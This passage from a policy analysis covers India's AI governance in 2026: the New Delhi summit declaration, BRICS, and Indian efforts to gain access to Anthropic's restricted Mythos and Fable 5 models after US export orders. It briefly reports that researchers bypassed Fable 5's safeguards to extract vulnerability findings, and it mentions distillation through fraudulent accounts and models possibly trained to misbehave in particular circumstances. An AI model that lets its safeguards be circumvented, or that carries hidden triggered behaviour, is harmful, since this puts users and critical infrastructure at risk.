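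The list of endorsers is stronger evidence for India's claim to have brought rich and poor countries together than for its claim to speak for the poor ones. About half of the 90 are developing countries. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* puts the share at 75%, but it also gives 35% for rich countries, which adds up to 110%. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the list. South Africa, Nigeria and Ghana are missing, as are Pakistan, Vietnam and Argentina. Some may be missing only because they sent no one with the authority to endorse.

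The United States and Britain endorsed the declaration after both refused to sign the Paris one. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the summit that Washington would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that the Trump administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules or new international bodies. That seems right, and it explains why Washington gave up so little by endorsing the declaration.

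Kratsios also used India's term "strategic autonomy" and offered American chips, cloud services and models as the way to achieve it, with sensitive data staying inside the buyer's borders. That arrangement gives a country control over its data but does not make its AI sovereign, because Washington could still restrict the chips or the models, as it did with some models within months.

China also endorsed the declaration, although its presence at the summit was small. The Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, the summit's second day. Getting both the United States and China to endorse the declaration was a diplomatic success for India, particularly since India had signed the US-led Pax Silica the day before its release.

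Kulkarni defends the summit in Organiser, a magazine linked to the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS. He attributes the broad support to the shift in focus from AI's harms to its benefits, which he says let governments that disagree about regulation reach agreement. This is a fair account of India's skill as a host, but it is weaker evidence of leadership, because India left out the subjects on which a leader of the Global South would have to win concessions, such as who may buy the best chips.

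### The complaint about safety

Critics also thought India had left out too much about risk. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public. *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, finds no commitment to enforceable safety standards or a shared research agenda, and no mechanism for dealing with bias, misuse of surveillance or lost jobs. It adds that earlier summits did not produce binding standards either. But Bletchley led to national safety institutes, and in Seoul 16 companies signed commitments on the safety of frontier models.

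In New Delhi, 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Sarvam, made voluntary promises to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI and to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. The second promise matters for safety because a model that behaves well in English may behave worse in a language nobody has tested it in. Neither promise covers the dangers of the most capable models. Elsewhere in the programme, Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report and several groups held sessions on testing.

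Kulkarni replies to the critics that AI governance is as much a question of development as of technology, and that non-binding frameworks are a necessary step towards binding ones. In July Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, gave an official answer of sorts, saying that the summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. None of the three appears in the declaration, although they may appear in the longer documents that accompanied it.

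Poorer countries also lose out when the text omits safety. Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, argues that international safety debates concentrate on frontier risks and ignore harms already common in Africa, such as targeted hate, discrimination and interference in elections. It wants developers to be held responsible for those harms from design through to use. India could have built a safety agenda around these concerns and still set itself apart from Bletchley.

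### Gains for India and for poorer countries

Companies used the summit to announce more than $200 billion of AI investment. Most of it came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance, which pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, which pledged $100 billion by 2035, both mainly to build in India. The total also includes older plans, such as Google's $15 billion data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, announced in October 2025. These pledges are statements of intent that run for up to a decade, and if the companies carry them out, the benefits will go overwhelmingly to India.

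There was no comparable sum for anyone else. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental body of developing countries, puts the low-end cost of building a data centre in the Asia-Pacific region at $5 million to $6 million per megawatt. At that price, the fund would pay for 500 to 600 megawatts, about half the capacity of a single data centre that Tata Consultancy Services announced with OpenAI at the summit.

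Some needs are much smaller. Dr Gitau, a speaker at a summit session covered in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year. That equals about 285 GPUs running constantly, so the estimate probably covers researchers and start-ups rather than a whole industry. If all 38,000 GPUs in India's public pool were running, they could supply those hours in under three days. At the pool's average price of ₹115 an hour, the hours would cost about ₹29 crore ($3.3 million), less than 0.3% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

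India presents its subsidised GPUs as a model for other countries to copy, but the declaration does not offer African researchers time on them. Such an offer would have been cheap, at least while so many of the GPUs were idle, and would have given the researchers practical help as well as language about access. Other speakers at the same session doubted that hardware was the main obstacle. Martin Tisné warned against "white elephant" data centres that nobody uses, a risk that India's own record illustrates, and Vilas Dhar compared "AI diffusion" to trickle-down economics.

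Research ICT Africa calls the summit's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It argues that the declaration barely explains how countries would fill gaps in infrastructure, computing power and capital, and that middle powers missed a chance to form a coalition. By contrast, the South Centre brief praises the summit for putting developing countries' priorities at the centre of the debate. The brief also asks for money and technical help to follow, so the two assessments differ more over how much credit India deserves for raising the subject than over what is missing.

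### The United Nations and BRICS

The UN now runs a separate process on AI, with a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. DFRLab finds it striking that the New Delhi declaration mentions neither. The South Centre brief describes the summit as "clearly linked" to the UN process, because the UN held a consultation for the Dialogue on its sidelines and many developing countries took part. Both accounts are accurate. India gave those countries a convenient place to be heard, but it did not use the declaration to link its initiatives to the UN bodies that might have continued them.

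Kirti Vardhan Singh led the Indian delegation at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*, he called the UN the right forum for agreement on AI governance and said the world must close "glaring capacity gaps" before the Global South could participate meaningfully. India had made the same general demand in New Delhi. In The Tribune's account, Singh did not ask for chips, computing power or assured access to models, although India had been discussing access to models with Washington only weeks earlier.

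The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue*, which concentrates on Africa, made a more specific request, for a dedicated global fund for compute in the Global South. In Geneva, Uruguay, not India, formally spoke for the developing countries as a bloc, in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The summit may still influence where later Dialogues are held, since the South Centre brief cites it as a precedent for holding them in developing countries.

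In 2026 India also chaired BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. The group's leaders had already declared in July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, that all countries have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, as D'Auria reported for the Brazilian presidency.

India put accessible AI resources on the agenda again when the BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The passage on AI resources went into a chair's statement, which carries less weight than a joint statement. Members could not agree on one because they were divided over the war in Iran, according to *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026).

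BRICS leaders adopted a joint declaration in New Delhi on 12 September. They recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development for all (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026). They also objected to unilateral tariff and non-tariff measures, which they said distort trade and conflict with World Trade Organization rules (Hindustan Times, *Terror, tariffs and AI*, 2026). Export controls on chips could count as non-tariff measures, but so could many other restrictions, and China, a BRICS member, has export controls of its own.

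## How did India respond when access to the strongest AI models was restricted?

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, less than two months after the New Delhi summit, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The model can find vulnerabilities in software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic restricted access to Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

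Press reports said about 40 organisations had access. *The Making of a Mythos* (Pradhan, 2026), a brief for an Indian defence think tank, counts more than 40, plus 11 better-known partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. That total is consistent with Anthropic's later figure of roughly 50. Most of the organisations were American, and none was an Indian company.

Within days, Indian companies were asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names three payment companies: One97 (the owner of Paytm), Razorpay and Pine Labs. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports that Nasscom also wrote to Anthropic, pointing out that systems around the world run on Indian software. This was a good argument, because although Indian users benefit when Apple or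 Microsoft fixes a flaw in its own product, neither company has much reason to check Finacle, the banking software that Infosys sells.

On 23 April Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called in the heads of India's banks and told them to secure their systems. Days later she called the new threat "as big as a threat of war". Officials asked both the US government and Anthropic for access. Kumar (2026), in *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*, reports that the government wanted access to be "equitable", though this is the newspaper's word, not a quotation from an official. The government declined to lobby for individual companies and focused on critical infrastructure such as banking, telecoms and power.

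Washington was reluctant to let Anthropic give more organisations access. Rudra Chaudhuri, who co-wrote the Carnegie India report on the TRUST initiative, attributes this to worries about security and proliferation. Pradhan cites another possible reason, that more users would leave less of Anthropic's computing power for the US government.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). India was one of those countries, along with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times list cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Officials told the Economic Times that fewer than ten Indian organisations had been admitted, from cybersecurity, telecoms, banking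 and finance, but would not name them.

That is a small number for a country of India's size, but 150 organisations across more than 15 countries averages under ten per country. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which relays the Economic Times report, says the big IT services companies were not on the list. Their absence was more awkward than the small number, because their software was the basis of Nasscom's case. India had also asked for access for CERT-In, its cybersecurity agency, and was still negotiating. Officials told Bloomberg for *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services had meanwhile begun testing their own software for weaknesses that Mythos might expose.

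### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general release. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The diffusion rule would have left Indians free to use American models through an app, but this order ended their access to two of them within hours.

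The US government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, though it had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The administration also said it feared misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

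American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, on 26 June. The US government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted by 9to5Mac. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only company affected.

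| 2026 | American organisations | Organisations in allied countries | Indian organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | Most of the roughly 50 partners | Britain's AI Security Institute and few, if any, others | None |
| 2 June, Mythos Preview | Already admitted | Admitted in several countries | Fewer than ten admitted |
| 12 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off |
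| 26 June, Mythos 5 | More than 100 readmitted | Still waiting | Still waiting |
| 1 July, Fable 5 | Restored | Restored | Restored |

### The assurance from Washington

Prime Minister Modi raised the subject on 17 June at the G7 summit in Evian, France, where leaders and the heads of several AI companies discussed access to frontier models. According to the text on PMINDIA, he said access to models useful for cybersecurity should be "broad and inclusive", then asked for it on behalf of "democratic nations". His request for the Global South, that "the benefits of AI" should reach every country, was weaker, because a country can benefit from a farming app without having a model that can check its banks for flaws. The argument from democracy suits India but would leave out much of the Global South, which India wants to lead.

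A week later, MeitY's S. Krishnan was in Washington for a summit of the Pax Silica countries. He met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, and told reporters on 25 June that the Americans had said access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was ensured" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026) reports that he told the South China Morning Post much the same.

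Helberg was more guarded in public. In Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*, he called the talks very sensitive and promised only a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing the models. Krishnan said in the same article that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners", which leaves Washington to decide who is trusted. The Indian embassy's post about the meeting mentioned AI adoption but not any assurance, and no published text appears to support one.

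Even if the assurance holds, it covers only technology that India already has, not the next model. Krishnan, speaking while Fable 5 was still switched off, also said the Americans were considering a review of models before release. That would make sudden withdrawals less likely, but it could make India wait longer for access.

### The turn towards Indian models

At home, the order strengthened the case for sovereign AI. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, nearly five times what the IndiaAI Mission is meant to spend in five years. Some technology leaders called for Indian frontier models, while Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group, thought India should concentrate on applications, according to Outlook Business.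 The government asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to look for gaps in the national AI strategy (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*).

The armed forces have gone furthest towards using Indian AI. In October Sarvam signed a five-year agreement with the defence ministry to develop AI for the army, navy and air force on infrastructure under Indian control, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). In November, unnamed officials told Business Standard that the government was likely to push for Indian models in critical state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace. One said the government might ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The government has not adopted this as policy.

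A complete ban would be hard to reconcile with what India asked for in the spring. Ministers wanted Mythos because they believed it could find flaws that other tools would miss, and CERT-In was on their list of users. Sarvam's larger model is too weak at coding to replace it for that purpose. A ban makes more sense where an outage or a leak would be worse than using a weaker model, such as in a military planning system cut off from the internet.

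The government has also changed its mind about regulation. Krishnan said in June that it was "not yet time" to regulate AI. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). By 23 October he said that the risks now justified a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports. The paper is late, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry blamed the pace of change in advanced models.

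### Are the limits discriminatory?

AI nonproliferation is the policy of limiting who can obtain the most capable AI systems or the means to build them. The case for applying it to a model like Mythos starts from the fact that such a model can find flaws for thieves as well as for banks trying to fix them. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to use that time. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

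Wider access also makes a model harder to protect. A small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the programme. Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. According to a commentary carried by LexisNexis, Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories did this through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. These risks are a good reason to vet users carefully but a weaker reason to exclude a country, since an Indian bank that has passed a security check is unlikely to pose the same risk as a fake account.

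Critics reply that India faces the same attacks as the United States without the same defences. Pradhan calls the logic of Glasswing "defensible", but objects that a private company decided who could defend themselves, without any law, treaty or accountability. Most of the first organisations given access were also American companies that already had strong security. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that selective access does the most harm in poorer countries whose institutions are least ready to cope. India can at least ask companies such as Infosys and Tata to work on the problem, an option many governments lack.

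The evidence only partly supports the complaint that US allies get access first. Chaudhuri expected Japan, South Korea, Australia and the main European powers to be first, but India entered Glasswing in the same round as most of them. Singapore, a rich country and a close US partner, had no direct access in May. Its senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, told parliament not to assume "that we will always have early access to every frontier model", according to ORF Middle East. The June order then cut off all non-Americans, so Britain and Japan lost access as completely as India did, apart from the early access given to Britain's AI Security Institute.

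A better complaint is that the decisions were arbitrary. The administration did not explain how it chose the organisations that got Mythos 5 back in June. It has since adopted a framework for reviewing the security risks of AI models, but AI Now Institute points out that neither the framework nor the government's evaluations are public. India therefore cannot tell what standard it must meet, or whether Washington applies the same one to others.

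Pranesh Prakash, a technology lawyer, thinks India should not have asked for access. In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, Prakash (2026) argues that smaller open-weight models can reproduce many of Mythos's published findings, and that most successful attacks use known, unpatched flaws. Pradhan cites similar experiments but notes that the cheaper models were less accurate. If Prakash is right, the restrictions protected little but also did India little harm, so critics cannot easily argue both that the limits are futile and that they leave India defenceless.

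### The comparison with nuclear nonproliferation

India has long made this kind of argument about nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, and forbids its other members to acquire any. India has always refused to sign because it considers the treaty discriminatory. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, suppliers restricted its access to nuclear technology for more than three decades.

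Several Indian writers have applied this history to AI. Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) discusses limits on chips and AI alongside earlier restrictions on nuclear, space and supercomputing technology. A commentary published by IMPRI, an Indian policy institute, compares America's lead in AI to its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and warns that Washington could use it to "lord it over" other countries. Ministers have been more careful, and neither Modi's speech in Evian nor Krishnan's reported remarks in Washington invoked the nuclear regime or called the limits discriminatory.

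Others doubt that the comparison with nuclear technology helps. Kapoor and Zutshi, of the Institute for Competitiveness, agree that India has faced denial before and responded by building its own capability. But they argue that nuclear programmes rest on physical materials and reach definite thresholds, while frontier AI keeps advancing, so a country that catches up once can fall behind again. Prakash rejects talk of "digital nukes" because he thinks American companies use it to justify barriers against Chinese and Indian competitors. C. Raja Mohan, a foreign policy scholar, accepts that nonproliferation norms will spread to AI and thinks "moral exhortation alone" will not let India avoid them. In *The Bhabha Blueprint* (2026), he recommends that India build capability at home while helping to write the norms.

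The nuclear comparison is a poor fit for the events of 2026 in one important respect. The treaty sorted countries into permanent classes by a published rule. In 2026 there was no published rule, and the June order treated all foreigners alike and lasted less than three weeks. The comparison would be much stronger if Washington drew up a permanent list of trusted countries and left India off it.

### A trusted corridor

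Chaudhuri (2026) draws a more practical lesson from nuclear history. *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, published in May, proposes a "Trusted AI Corridor", a set of protocols under which American developers could legally share their most capable models with Indian companies and officials. In return, India would give security assurances and might have to adjust its own regulations. Chaudhuri argues that India, unlike US treaty allies, has no procedures for receiving controlled technology. Getting jet engines and drones to India took enormous effort.

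Chaudhuri's precedent is the India-US nuclear agreement, negotiated between 2005 and 2008, which reopened civil nuclear trade to India without requiring it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Officials throughout the US government resisted such exceptions, and he says a push from the White House overcame their resistance. Chaudhuri thinks India has bargaining power because Microsoft and Google had invested over $30 billion in the country in eight months, and the Indian government could make business harder for companies that withhold their best models. Kapoor and Zutshi are less confident, noting that India is Anthropic's second-largest market and that this made no difference once the White House had decided.

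The corridor remains a proposal. It would help most by telling Indian organisations what they must do to qualify for access. It would probably do less to help them keep that access, since Britain's established channels did not keep Fable 5 running there when the June order came. To protect access better, an agreement would have to bind the US government itself, for example by requiring a notice period before any cut-off. India could then hold Washington to the assurance Krishnan described. But the nuclear agreement was an exception for one country, and a similar one for AI would not help the rest of the Global South.

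### Other countries and Chinese models

India could also form a coalition. In ThePrint's *India’s best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta of the Portulans Institute say a sovereign frontier laboratory is beyond India's means. They propose pooling Taiwanese and Korean computing power, Gulf energy, European research and Indian talent. In June, India and France agreed to set up a working group on AI governance, which García Herrero and Dutta treat as a first step. A coalition of that size could bargain with American developers, but it would have no frontier model of its own to fall back on, and much of its hardware would still be subject to US export controls.

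Indian companies can already run Chinese open-weight models on their own servers without sending data abroad. Prakash regards this as the answer to dependence on either power. Chaudhuri would not let Chinese closed models near sensitive systems, and says that using them to find and fix flaws would be "bordering on reckless" for a country with a militarised, disputed border with China. He is more receptive to open-weight models, which engineers say they can make safe and which Indian developers use even though strategists dislike the idea. Local hosting protects against a cut-off, but it does not reveal whether the developer trained the model to behave badly in particular circumstances. That risk matters far more for a power grid than for a customer service tool.

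Chinese models also lag behind comparable American ones, by 7 to 18 months in Chaudhuri's estimate, which would put a match for Mythos Preview between November 2026 and October 2027. According to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026), open-weight models can already replace American ones for many commercial and government uses, but India has fewer proven alternatives for frontier cybersecurity and advanced coding. A year's delay is tolerable for translation or office work, but it could give attackers with a stronger model a year to find flaws in an Indian bank's systems before the bank does.
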